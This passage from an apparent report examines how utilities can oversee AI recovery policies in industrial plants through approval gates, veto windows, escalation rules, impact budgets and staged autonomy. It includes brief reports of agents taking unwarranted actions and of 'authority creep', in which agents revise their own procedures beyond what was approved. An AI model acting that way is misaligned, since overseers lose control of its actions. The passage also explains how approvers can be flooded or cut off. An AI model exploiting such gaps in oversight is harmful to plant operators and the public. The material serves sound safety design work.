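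An earlier survey by SANS, from 2023, was more reassuring. It found that 56 per cent of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running their engineering systems in a reduced or manual capacity during an incident. The two surveys' figures are compatible, because a plan for reduced operation need not cover full production or last for two days.

Two days is short compared with many recoveries. In the 2025 survey, more than half of the incidents took at least two days to remedy after containment, and about a fifth took more than a month. Remedying an incident includes removing every trace of the attacker, and many plants will have run normally for part of that time. Michael Hoffman concludes in a piece for SANS that organisations have become better at detecting incidents but remain much worse at restoring operations safely and confidently.

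Practitioners expect recovery from a severe attack to be slightly slower than the recoveries reported in the 2025 survey, in which 37 per cent of incidents were remedied within a day of containment. In the 2026 survey, 27 per cent of respondents believed they could restore their most critical facility within a day after an attack that forced manual operation or a full rebuild of the control systems, and another 25 per cent within two to seven days. Among organisations that tested their plans every year and included control systems in their continuity planning, 46 per cent expected to recover within a day. Hinton notes that these are estimates, and that the data-protection company Cohesity found real recoveries took about twice as long as planned.

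Manual operation also depends on a few experienced people. In the 2026 survey, 68 per cent of respondents said losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk. Automation can make this worse. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment without it. If a recovery policy handled every small incident, staff would get no practice before facing one it could not handle. A utility can guard against this by having operators run part of the plant by hand several times a year, with the policy switched off, and recording how long they can keep it up.

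## Whether human approval catches bad actions

Rollback cannot remove water that has already flooded a room or give customers back the hours they spent without power. It is safer to stop a bad action before it starts, and an approval gate does this by requiring a person's consent. Three other arrangements also pass for human oversight. They differ from a gate in what happens when nobody responds:

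| Arrangement | If nobody responds | What a person can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The action does not happen | The action |
| Veto window | The action goes ahead when the window closes | The action, by objecting in time |
| Stop button | The policy keeps acting | Later actions and, at best, the rest of the current one |
| After-the-fact review | The action has already happened | A repetition |

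A stop button can do harm because, like a crash, it may leave an action unfinished. Reviewing actions after an attack does not delay the response and can reveal a pattern of errors, but it is suitable only for actions whose mistakes the plant can withstand.

### What a gate needs

An approver adds most when they have information that the policy lacks. Le and Stadler's policy uses only counts of data packets. An operator can look at the water level, check the maintenance diary, or phone the engineer whose password someone has just used. An operator who sees only the same packet counts has little basis for disagreeing with the policy.

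The approver also needs enough time to review that information and must understand the process well enough to know what a reset would do to it at that moment. An IT security analyst may recognise an intrusion without knowing that the inlet valve stays open while its controller restarts.

Finally, the approver must be free to refuse. For that, the outcome of doing nothing must be tolerable, because an operator can hardly refuse an action if the plant will flood without it. Freedom to refuse also depends on management, because operators will learn to approve if the utility investigates every refusal that turns out badly but no approvals.

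The argument for approval gates has four premises: a learned policy will sometimes propose a bad action, a person can notice this, the person will then refuse, and the plant can tolerate the delay. Tests of learned policies support the first premise. Whether the fourth holds depends on how fast losses grow during the wait. The second and third are about human behavior, and researchers have tested them mostly outside control rooms.

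### Analysts who see a wrong verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a needless reset. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the software did not flag. An approval gate does not prevent omissions, because the software sends no request.

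In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) measured both types of error among 167 professional security analysts. The trial tested a product made by Microsoft, Bono's employer. Each analyst sorted 25 reported emails into malicious and harmless. One group worked without AI, and another saw the AI's verdict with a short reason for it. A third group received the emails in the order the AI had chosen but did not know about the AI.

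The AI had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email that the AI supposedly considered harmless and one harmless email that it supposedly considered malicious, both with plausible reasons. These are the shares of analysts who got the two emails wrong:

| Planted error | With the AI's verdict | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
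| Malicious email labelled harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email labelled malicious | 54% | 48% |

The first row is strong evidence of omission, since a reassuring verdict from the AI made analysts almost three times as likely to miss an attack. The second row is the closest match to an unwarranted action, but its difference was not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts did not automatically accept the AI's verdicts that emails were malicious. But each analyst judged only one such email, so the true effect could be anything from about 13 percentage points fewer errors to 25 points more.

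More than half of the analysts who saw the AI's verdict accepted its false alarm. Analysts without AI did only slightly better, so the emails themselves probably caused much of the difficulty, rather than deference to the AI. The scoring also encouraged suspicion, because analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. A plant operator who knows that a needless reset does harm would have different incentives.

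An approver who performed like these analysts would catch 46 per cent of unwarranted actions and refuse 12 per cent of sound ones. The invented example of a gate's costs used rates of 70 and 5 per cent. With the analysts' rates, the gate in that example would break even at a loss of about $53,000 a minute instead of $90,000.

The results also depend on what happens to requests the operator doesn't see in time. Suppose the same rates apply and the operator sees only 80 per cent of requests in time. An approval gate blocks the rest automatically, so it stops about 57 per cent of bad actions but also 30 per cent of good ones. A veto window lets the unseen requests through, so it stops about 37 per cent of bad actions and 10 per cent of good ones.

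The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Operators may therefore approve more actions than they should if approval takes one click and refusal requires a written justification.

Experts doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected it and four that did not. All four had tested experts on realistic tasks, while several of the nine had paid online workers to make judgements in which they had no stake. In an experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy were less susceptible than the general public. However, Bono's analysts were professionals doing a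 familiar task, and they still missed many of the attacks that the AI had labelled harmless.

### Too many requests, or too few

The most detailed figures on repeated approval come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97 per cent of requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the requests were probably safe.

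A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the software vendor Hyrax, Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6 per cent). They caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic used its data to justify replacing most approvals with the classifier, and programmers have less at stake than plant operators. Still, the result is a reason to put an automatic check, such as a safety shield, before human approval, so that approval is not the only defence.

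Security centres have a similar problem with alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications. It defines alert fatigue as the point at which at least one of three measures exceeds what the centre can tolerate: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, or the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming for those marked severe, or trusting the tool's severity score. An attacker can then go unnoticed among the alerts they don't examine.

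Software can filter, rank or combine alerts before an analyst sees them, but Ndichu and colleagues found little evidence from working security operations centres that such systems stay effective. The closest earlier work to theirs is *Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres*, a 2025 survey by Tariq and colleagues in *ACM Computing Surveys*. It groups the research by how far software automates the analyst's work, augments it or collaborates with the analyst.

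A recovery policy might send far fewer requests than either of these systems. One operator could handle about three false alarms a day, but a shared on-call service for 30 such plants would receive about 86 a day. If a single plant produced only 11 a year, fatigue would not be a concern, but the operator would get almost no practice in judging requests.

People may also scrutinise an AI less as they get used to it. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that over-reliance grew as participants in an experiment kept working with an AI, although long and tiring sessions may partly explain this. In the same research programme, pilots said they would not trust AI blindly but rejected the idea of checking every recommendation.

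### Control rooms and the loss of practice

Evidence from plant control rooms is mostly about whether AI advice helps. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested how 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, handled three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had no special aids. A second had prioritised alarms, a third also had on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both, plus an AI that detected the fault early and listed the recovery steps.

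For the two simpler faults, the group with AI recovered faster than the group with the same aids but no AI. AI advice did not significantly improve the outcome in the hardest case, in which the reactor was in danger of overheating and alarms filled the screen. Prioritising the alarms reduced errors, but operators with prioritised alarms set the cooling less accurately than those with no aids. During an attack, an approver may also face many alarms when the policy's request arrives.

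The four groups differed in how much help they received, and none was assigned wrong advice, so the experiment did not test whether operators would refuse a bad proposal. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports that advice based partly on reinforcement learning lowered operators' perceived workload and improved their awareness of the situation. These effects may leave operators more attention for checking the advice, or make them more willing to accept it. There seems to be no published experiment in which plant operators had to approve or refuse a learned policy's recovery actions, some of them deliberately wrong.

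A second danger is that operators can lose their skills over years of relying on automation. Amazu and colleagues point out that operators whom automation has left "out of the loop" suddenly become critical when it fails. The measurements of lost skill come from other fields. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation reduced. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. In Polish hospitals, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The comparison was observational, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed.

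Requiring human approval prevents only some of this skill loss. An operator who approves resets still practises deciding when to reset, but not resetting the controller or running the pump by hand. An operator who merely follows the recommendation doesn't even practise the decision. Skill loss then makes approval less effective, because an operator who no longer understands the process cannot tell a sound action from a harmful one.

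### When approval becomes a formality

Critics argue that approval gates can protect the company more than the plant. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a person may remain formally responsible while the system shifts their attention and confidence. Suppose an operator has 20 seconds to judge a reset, sees only the policy's own estimate, and has approved the last 200 requests without trouble. If the reset floods the pump room, the log will contain the operator's approval, and the operator will take the blame for a mistake they had no realistic chance of catching.

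This objection is decisive when the approver lacks the information, time or competence to judge an action, or the freedom to refuse it. Fixing these problems might make approval effective, but the evidence for the remedies is uneven.

Researchers have tested only indirectly whether people catch more bad actions when they receive fewer approval requests. Anthropic's catch rate fell over a session, which suggests that fewer requests would help, though people who reach their fiftieth request may also be tired for other reasons. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of whole plans, compared with 3 per cent of single requests. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous. In a plant, an operator could approve a complete recovery sequence, and the AI would ask again only if a measurement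 departed from the plan.

**Independent sensor readings.** Like a safety shield, an approver needs some information that an intruder cannot falsify, such as the position of a separate float switch. The approver could also check a maintenance diary for an explanation of traffic that looks like an intrusion. The case for providing this information is strong, but there seem to be no published tests of whether it helps people who approve recovery actions.

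The order in which the approver receives information may also matter. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. A control-room screen could show the water level and the diary, ask the approver whether the controller needs a reset, and only then show the proposal. This takes longer, so it suits a restart better than an urgent isolation.

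Researchers have tested AI explanations in many settings, with mixed results. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its advice, whether or not the advice was right. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easier than solving the problem alone. An operator can check "the tank will overflow in 40 minutes" against the level and the inflow, but has no quick way to check "the probability of an intrusion is 62 per cent".

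How an AI presents its advice also matters. In the experiment in *Engaging with AI* (2025), users were more likely to follow right advice and less likely to follow wrong advice when the AI asked them questions that prompted reflection. Showing users the AI's past performance did not stop them from following its mistakes. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) calls studies of how such signals change security analysts' decisions "scant".

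In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an AI assistant they built during 14 months in a university's security centre. It gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report. Analysts used it for the last four months and reused its output in more than 90 per cent of cases. They adopted it much more readily once it presented evidence in a form that was easy to verify, including screenshots of each lookup. But the researchers planted no errors in the output, so the high rate of reuse does not show how carefully analysts checked it.

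A learned policy's reasons are harder to state. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini call this an "open challenge" in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*. They plan to use counterfactual explanations, which identify the change in the measurements that would have led to a different action. For example, the explanation for a reset might be that the policy would have waited if traffic to the controller had been a third lower. They report no tests with grid operators. A rollback plan could be easier to judge, because the operator only has to decide whether the reversal would work in time. However, there seem to be no published tests of whether a rollback plan helps people refuse bad actions.

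A utility could drill its operators by occasionally sending them a harmful proposal that the software will not execute even if they approve it. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans. Bono's trial shows that planted errors can measure how well people check, but it did not test whether regular drills improve their checking.

A drill has to count wrongly refused actions too, because an operator who refuses everything will catch every planted error. Drill designers also have to choose the share of errors carefully. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a medical experiment with a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. The researchers wanted enough mistakes to measure over-reliance, but not so many that participants would stop trusting the system. A utility could plant errors much less often, but would then learn slowly. Planting 20 errors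 at one a month would take almost two years, and if operators caught 14 of them, their true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent.

### Priorities set in advance

People can also guide a policy without judging each action. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, tested a way to change a trained policy's priorities without retraining it. They wrote the priorities as a scoring rule and ran the policy in CybORG, a simulator of office-style networks, with no operators taking part.

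The original policy earned nothing for protecting three critical servers, which handle logins, a database and a website. The researchers built a second policy that favours actions to protect them, and blended the two:

π(a) = (1 − α) · π₁(a) + α · π₂(a).

Here π₁(a) and π₂(a) are the probabilities that the original and second policies choose action a, and α is the weight on the new priorities. An adaptive version keeps α at 0 until it detects that an attacker has hit a critical server, then sets it to 1. For comparison, the researchers retrained the original policy with a bonus for protecting the servers.

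These are the results on a network of 16 machines when the priority was to keep all three servers available. The last column covers the rest of the network, and a perfect score is zero:

| Defender | Steps that served the priority | Damage index for the servers | Score for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 0% | 0.61 | −3,199 |
| Original policy | 0% | 0.61 | −588 |
| Equal blend (α = 0.5) | 53% | 0.15 | −1,947 |
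| New priorities only (α = 1) | 100% | 0.09 | −5,492 |
| Adaptive | 52% | 0.08 | −1,842 |
| Retrained with the larger bonus | 89% | 0.01 | −1,146 |

The guidance greatly reduced the damage to the servers but left the rest of the network worse off. With α at 1, the rest of the network did worse than with no defensive action. Retraining gave the best balance here, but it failed on a network of 46 machines, where only 6 per cent of the retrained policy's steps served the priority. The adaptive version still protected the servers on that network, but its score for the rest was −11,206, compared with −8,343 for monitoring alone. When the priority was confidentiality, which involves fewer servers, its score was −3,264.

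Mujtaba and colleagues consider the adaptive version a balanced and practical solution. That description fits the smaller network better than the larger one, at least when availability is the priority. The adaptive version also reacts only after a server has been hit, which leaves the server unprotected for one step. In a plant, an attacker could open a valve during that step.

Such guidance could reduce the number of approval requests operators receive, because the policy would already reflect what they most want to protect. Each action would still need a check. Every test included an attacker, so the results do not show whether the new priorities would cause more or fewer needless actions in a plant that is not under attack. For example, a policy that puts protecting the pump's controller first might reset it more often, and a person or another system would have to decide whether each reset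 was warranted.

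## Escalation rules: which actions need whose consent

An escalation rule determines which of a policy's actions run automatically, which need a person's consent, and whose. The rule can depend on five things:

- whether staff can undo the action, and how soon they would have to start
- how much equipment and how many people it affects
- how long it will be until the attack does harm
- how strong the evidence for the diagnosis is
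- whether the approver is reachable

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a general design for systems of AI agents, uses some of the same inputs. It treats the risk of an action as

risk = probability of harm × severity × exposure,

where exposure is the range of equipment or people affected. Depending on this risk, its confidence, the action's reversibility and the agent's authority, the system proceeds, proceeds with a warning, tries again or switches to a fallback.

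Like a limit on average harm, this product can hide a rare disaster that a small utility would not survive. Some actions therefore need consent, or a ban, however unlikely the harm is. A water utility could use four levels:

| Level | Suitable actions | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act and log | Harmless if mistaken, or an emergency step approved in advance | Engineers, when they write the rule | Record more network traffic |
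| Act with a veto window | Easy to undo and limited in scope | The operator on duty, by objecting in time | Disconnect the engineering workstation |
| Act only after consent | Hard to undo, or could interrupt service | The operator, plus a control engineer if a program changes | Reload a PLC's program |
| Never act | Could do severe harm, or nobody has tested it | Staff, with their own tools | Change a safety controller or the chlorine dose |

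Some commands may deserve two approvers. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces a NIST security control that requires two authorised people to approve chosen commands, as a protection against dishonest insiders. NIST also tells organisations to consider the risk of this requirement when public safety depends on an immediate response. If two people each independently answer 80 per cent of requests in time, both will answer in time for 64 per cent of requests, and at least one will for 96 per cent. Requiring both approvals therefore suits reloading a program, but for an urgent isolation it is safer to let either person approve.

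### One incident, step by step

Suppose a water plant's tank is filling by one percentage point a minute. Its PLC should close the inlet valve at 80 per cent. A second motorised valve, further upstream, has its own wiring and takes two minutes to close. It is night, and an operator and a control engineer are on call.

| Time | What happens | Proposed action | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | An engineer's account logs in from an unfamiliar place | Record the session | Act and log |
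| 02:25 | The account opens a programming session that is not in the maintenance diary | Disconnect the engineering workstation from the PLCs | Veto window of five minutes |
| 02:28 | The valve's closing level changes from 80 to 110 per cent | Disconnect the workstation at once and restore the old setting | Act and log |
| 02:34 | The water passes 80 per cent and the valve stays open | Close the upstream valve, then reload the PLC's program | Consent for each |
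| 02:44 | A separate float switch trips at 90 per cent, and nobody has answered | Close the upstream valve | Act and log, approved in advance |

The login is weak evidence of an attack because engineers travel, but recording the session does no harm if the suspicion is wrong. The programming session is stronger evidence. Disconnecting the workstation leaves the PLC running the plant, and one command reconnects it, but the disconnection could cut off an engineer making an urgent repair, so the operator gets five minutes to object.

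The setpoint changes before those five minutes are over. A tank can't be 110 per cent full, so with the new setting the valve would never close. The rule now cancels the rest of the window, because the evidence is stronger and an overflow has become likely. Restoring 80 per cent would be correct even if an honest engineer had mistyped the number, so the policy allows this without a certain diagnosis. The attempt fails because the intruder has changed the PLC's password, as attackers did in July 2026.

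The veto window left the workstation connected at 02:25, which allowed the intruder to use it to change the setting three minutes later. A utility whose engineers rarely make repairs at night could reasonably choose a shorter window for those hours.

At 02:34 the tank is 20 minutes from overflowing. Closing the upstream valve would stop the plant's intake, so the policy requires the AI to request approval first. By 02:44 the float switch, which works independently of the PLC, has confirmed the high level. The engineers decided months ago that the valve should close at this point unless someone has refused. The valve is shut by 02:46, and the level stops rising below 92 per cent.

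Reloading the PLC's program still needs consent. If the town has six hours of stored water, the next harm is now hours away instead of minutes, so staff have time to find out what the intruder changed.

### When nobody answers

The ten-minute wait in this example comes from the time available. The overflow was 20 minutes away, the valve needs two minutes, and the engineers kept eight in reserve in case the valve was slow or the inflow higher than expected:

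20 − 2 − 8 = 10 minutes.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe applies the same reasoning in its international regulation for cars that keep their own lane. The car must request a handover early enough for the driver to take over safely. For an event it knows about in advance, it must make the request while it still has time to stop itself if the driver does not respond. A recovery policy should likewise require the AI to request consent while a safe fallback is still possible.

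Unlike a car, which can usually stop, some plants have no safe fallback. Closing the upstream valve is a good fallback only because the town has stored water. If closing it would immediately leave a hospital without water, engineers would have to compare that harm with the overflow in advance, whatever time-out they chose.

Silence should never count as consent. An approval gate that opens by itself after ten minutes gives people ten minutes to veto the action, so the utility should use it only for actions that can acceptably go ahead unless someone objects. In the example, the valve closes because the float switch has met a condition that engineers approved, and the lack of an answer would not have been enough on its own.

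### Approval in advance

Power grids have long used advance approval for drastic actions. A remedial action scheme is an automatic control that detects a predefined condition and responds by disconnecting generators or customers, or by rearranging the grid. *Remedial Action Schemes (RAS) to Quickly and Affordably Connect New Generation and Large Loads* (Levitt, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1,000-megawatt customer served by two lines that can carry 500 megawatts each. If one line fails, the scheme immediately halves the customer's demand so the other line does not overload.

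NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) sets out how these schemes get approved in North America. The owner submits the triggering conditions, actions and supporting studies to the regional reliability coordinator, which normally has four months to review them. The owner must resolve any problems before the scheme enters service. Each time the scheme operates or fails to operate, the owner has 120 days to help analyse whether the trigger was appropriate and the response worked. Planners re-evaluate every scheme at least once every five years.

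Whether approving a rule in advance counts as human approval of the action depends on the rule. A person who approves "close the upstream valve when the float switch trips" has consented to that action, as an engineer does when setting a relay. But approving "reset a PLC when the policy's estimated probability of an attack reaches 60 per cent" leaves the decision to the policy.

A person who approves an action months ahead cannot know what state the plant will be in when the action runs. A technician might be working inside the pipe that the valve controls. Grid operators reduce this problem by arming a scheme only when conditions call for it and warning the parties involved, as Levitt and colleagues describe. A water utility could let the shift operator arm the valve closure each evening and disarm it during maintenance. The operator would then judge current conditions without having to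 answer within ten minutes.

Government guidance on AI in critical infrastructure, as reported by Cybersecurity Dive, calls for protocols that prevent an AI model from taking potentially dangerous actions without human oversight. A fixed trigger that an operator arms probably meets that standard, while blanket permission for a learned policy probably does not.

Retraining also complicates approval. NERC's standard requires new approval for any change to a scheme's logic that goes beyond correcting errors. The learned voltage policy in Jiangsu changed twice a week, so it would have changed about 35 times during a four-month review. A utility can avoid this problem by keeping the trigger and the emergency action outside the learned policy, so that retraining does not alter them.

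People may also need advance permission to overrule the automation. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes an "audited override" that lets designated staff bypass automated access controls in predefined circumstances, such as a threat to life. The system records each use. A plant could give its shift operator a similar override for an action limit that blocks a rescue.

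### An attacker who targets the approver

An intruder can exploit either an approval gate or a veto window by cutting the link to the operator. The system then cannot take any defensive action that needs approval. If an action goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it, the intruder can use false traffic to trigger it needlessly, and the only person who could stop it is cut off. Engineers have to decide for each action which outcome would be worse.

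A regular test message shows whether the link to the operator works, so the software can distinguish an operator who is busy from one who never received the request. The veto window should start only when the operator's device confirms that it has displayed the request. If the link fails, the software can suspend all veto windows and try a second channel, such as a telephone network that does not pass through the plant. Meanwhile, it could take only harmless actions and emergency steps approved in advance. Approvals should also come from a separate device, since an intruder who controls the operator's screen could otherwise click "approve".

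An intruder can also leave the link intact and flood the approver with requests. Sorting the requests by how soon harm would occur puts the filling tank ahead of a suspicious login. Combining requests that appear to have the same cause shortens the queue, but approving 20 resets at once has a much larger effect than approving one and may require someone more senior. Veto windows should be limited to one or two open at a time, because an operator cannot object to a request they have not yet read.

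### Limits on the scope of impact

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Arun Malik, 2026) reports operating results for AI agents that diagnose and repair faults in routers, switches, load balancers and firewalls in Microsoft's cloud network. Before each repair, the system works out which services and customers would be affected if the repair went wrong. It also checks that other equipment could take over from the device and that no other repair under way would make the effect worse. If the possible impact exceeds a set threshold, the system blocks the repair and refers it to a person.

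The agents resolved more than 90 per cent of incidents with well-understood causes by themselves. In less than 5 per cent of cases they made an unnecessary repair, and none of these repairs affected customers. A companion paper, *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026), covers about 18 months on a network with over 12 million devices and some 3,000 incidents a day. Common incidents had taken an average of 10.2 hours to resolve, and those the agents resolved alone took 5 minutes. The agents' actions caused no incident in the two most severe classes.

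The two times are not fully comparable because the agents passed difficult cases to people. Malik also doesn't report the thresholds or how many actions they blocked, so it is unclear how much the thresholds contributed to the safety record.

Network equipment is also a much easier case than a physical process. When a router goes out of service, traffic can take another path, and restoring a saved configuration undoes most mistakes. A small town may have only one inlet valve, and restoring its settings doesn't bring back water that has overflowed. The incidents were mostly faults such as broken hardware and software bugs, but an attacker who knew the threshold could provoke actions that stay just below it.

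Grid operators set simpler limits on remedial action schemes. According to Levitt and colleagues, the Southwest Power Pool in the central United States allows a scheme to cut off at most 200 megawatts of customer demand and 600 megawatts of generation by default. California's grid operator allows 250 megawatts of customer demand after a single failure, and PJM, which serves much of the eastern United States, allows none. A fixed limit is cruder than Microsoft's calculation, but it does not depend on a map of the network, which an intruder might have altered.

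### Small actions that add up

Setting a threshold for each action does not limit the combined risk of many actions. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents, each with its own spending limit, at a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every purchase passed its own check, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times its $250,000 limit. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times the limit.

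A shared budget prevented this in all 300 runs. Before each purchase, the software added a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after any cancellation or refund, and blocked the purchase if the total exceeded the limit. Stopping everything once losses reached the limit worked less well. Exposure ended at 1.03 times the limit when the software detected losses instantly, and at 2.2 times when it detected them late.

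A water utility could measure such a budget in household-hours of lost supply. A reset that leaves 300 households without water for ten minutes would use 50 household-hours. With a daily budget of 200, the policy could make four such resets by itself, and the fifth would need consent.

In the simulation, the budget allowed only 14 per cent of the purchases in the rush, but a plant under a real attack might need all its resets. An intruder could also use up the budget with false alarms before the main attack. The budget's estimates can be too low, particularly when one cause makes many actions fail together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose letting a person approve actions that exceed the budget. The software would record these separately so that they do not raise the limit for later actions.

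Measuring harm per action can understate the harm a utility suffers per response. If every response to an attack takes 100 actions and one of them floods a room, only 1 per cent of actions do harm, but every response causes a flood. *G-CARB* (2026) reports tests of language-model agents in which a method kept the rate of harmful steps within its limit, but the average harm per task exceeded that limit. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents, accordingly recommends that organisations authorise simultaneous actions, the order of actions and their total exposure together, for a fixed period.

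### From advice to automation

A new policy should start with few permissions. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) proposes three tests for AI agents that analyse satellite images after disasters, and a plant could adapt them. The agent first works through prepared tasks, some with no right answer, to test whether it holds back when it should. This test also requires consistent success over repeated attempts. A policy that is right 95 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, gets eight in a row right only 66 per cent of the time. The agent then replays past events, and finally runs on live events without releasing anything.

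The prepared tasks for a recovery policy should include quiet nights and maintenance jobs. Replaying old incidents is less informative than replaying old images, because the incident records show only what followed the operators' actions. If the policy would have closed a different valve, someone has to simulate the result.

After these tests the policy can give advice, while staff record which proposals they accept. Ghanem would then automate only passive, reversible steps, such as extra logging. Automated isolation could follow, with a window in which staff can veto it, and restarts would come last, if at all. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) suggests writing each stage as a contract that lists the permitted tools, required evidence, approval gates, rollback and audit duties, and success criteria.

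Microsoft's agents advance when they meet targets for successful repairs, speed, needless actions, rollbacks and human overrides. A plant cannot copy this directly. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of responses fail takes about 300 consecutive successes. A network with 3,000 incidents a day can collect those quickly, but a plant with one attack a year would need 300 years, so it would have to rely on staged attacks and on results from similar plants.

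Stepping back requires much less evidence. A utility could return the affected actions to the consent level after any of these events:

- an unwarranted action reaches the equipment
- a rollback fails or takes longer than planned
- the safety shield starts to block many more proposals than usual
- engineers change the plant or retrain the policy
- an independent sensor fails
- operators repeatedly overrule the policy or miss planted errors in a drill

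The Microsoft system automatically reduces the agents' authority over a category of incident after too many failures in that category, and a general rise in failures can return the whole system to only giving advice. A plant should prepare for an intruder who deliberately causes failures to switch the policy off. The float switch and upstream valve, which do not depend on the policy, should therefore keep working at every stage.

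A person should decide whether to restore authority. Agents at the highest of Arun Malik's five levels can revise their own procedures, which in a plant would change what the engineers had approved. Malik warns of "authority creep", in which a system gradually takes on actions that nobody has validated. A utility can check for this by comparing its log of automatic actions with the approved list each month.

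## The evidence and rules that autonomy would have to satisfy

Before a utility moves an action from "only after consent" to "act and log", someone has to judge whether the evidence justifies the change. In several dangerous industries, engineers present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

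A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A utility can reduce this danger by asking reviewers who did not build the policy to look for evidence against each claim.

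### A case for one unattended reset

"The recovery policy is safe" is too vague to test. A usable claim names the plant, the version of the policy and the action. For example: "Version 12 may reset the PLC that runs this plant's pump, at most once an hour and without asking anyone, and will do no more harm on average than if it waited for consent." The case then breaks this into sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | Where today's evidence stops |
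|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis is right often enough | Months of quiet operation, maintenance jobs and staged attacks | Le and Stadler had an attacker in every episode |
| The reset leaves the plant safe | Timed resets of real equipment at many tank levels | Their model has instant resets and no water level |
| An intruder cannot trigger or exploit the reset | Attacks by testers who know the policy | Published attacks on "safe" learned controllers involve robots and driving |
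| A shield stops what the policy gets wrong | Trials with the shield on and off | Ghanem reports no trial with it off |
| Staff can reverse a bad reset in time | Timed drills that include failed restarts | There seem to be no published drills with a learned policy |
| Waiting for consent would do more harm | Measured approval times and rates of loss | There seem to be no published approval times for OT |
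| The case holds after changes | New tests after retraining or plant work | Most studies test one fixed configuration |

A recent detector illustrates how demanding the first row is. *Trace2ST* (2026) describes a detector that uses a language model to reconstruct a PLC's program from records of its inputs and outputs. The reconstructed program computes what each command should have been, and a large, lasting difference from the actual command suggests an attack. On a testbed that connects real controllers to a simulated plant, this rule caught a 96-second attack that manipulated a pump's command. It also raised 12 false alarms in 64 hours.

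The rule's 12 false alarms are far fewer than the 489 alarms from a fixed normal range on the raw signal. But at that rate, resetting a controller after every alarm would cause about 1,640 unwarranted resets a year. The test data contained only one attack of this kind on the water-treatment process, so the share of attacks that the rule would catch is unknown.

A reset can be unsafe even when the diagnosis is correct, as the robot collision in *RISK* showed. Tests therefore have to start from states an intruder has prepared, as well as from normal operation.

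The sub-claims can support one another, so none has to be perfect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a policy orders 10 unwarranted resets a year and that 5 per cent of them come when the tank's level makes a reset dangerous. The shield misses one in ten of these, and the rollback fails one time in five. The expected number of harmful resets is then

10 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01 a year,

or one in a century. Multiplying in this way is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If a single false level reading defeats both the shield and the rollback, only the first two factors count, and the plant can expect a harmful reset every two years.

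Ghanem's shield checks the plant's constraints, the change-control rules, the approvals and whether a rollback is feasible. It makes these checks using the same estimate of the plant's state as the policy, so a wrong estimate can cause errors in both. A reviewer would want at least one safeguard, such as a float switch, that does not depend on that estimate.

### How many clean trials are enough

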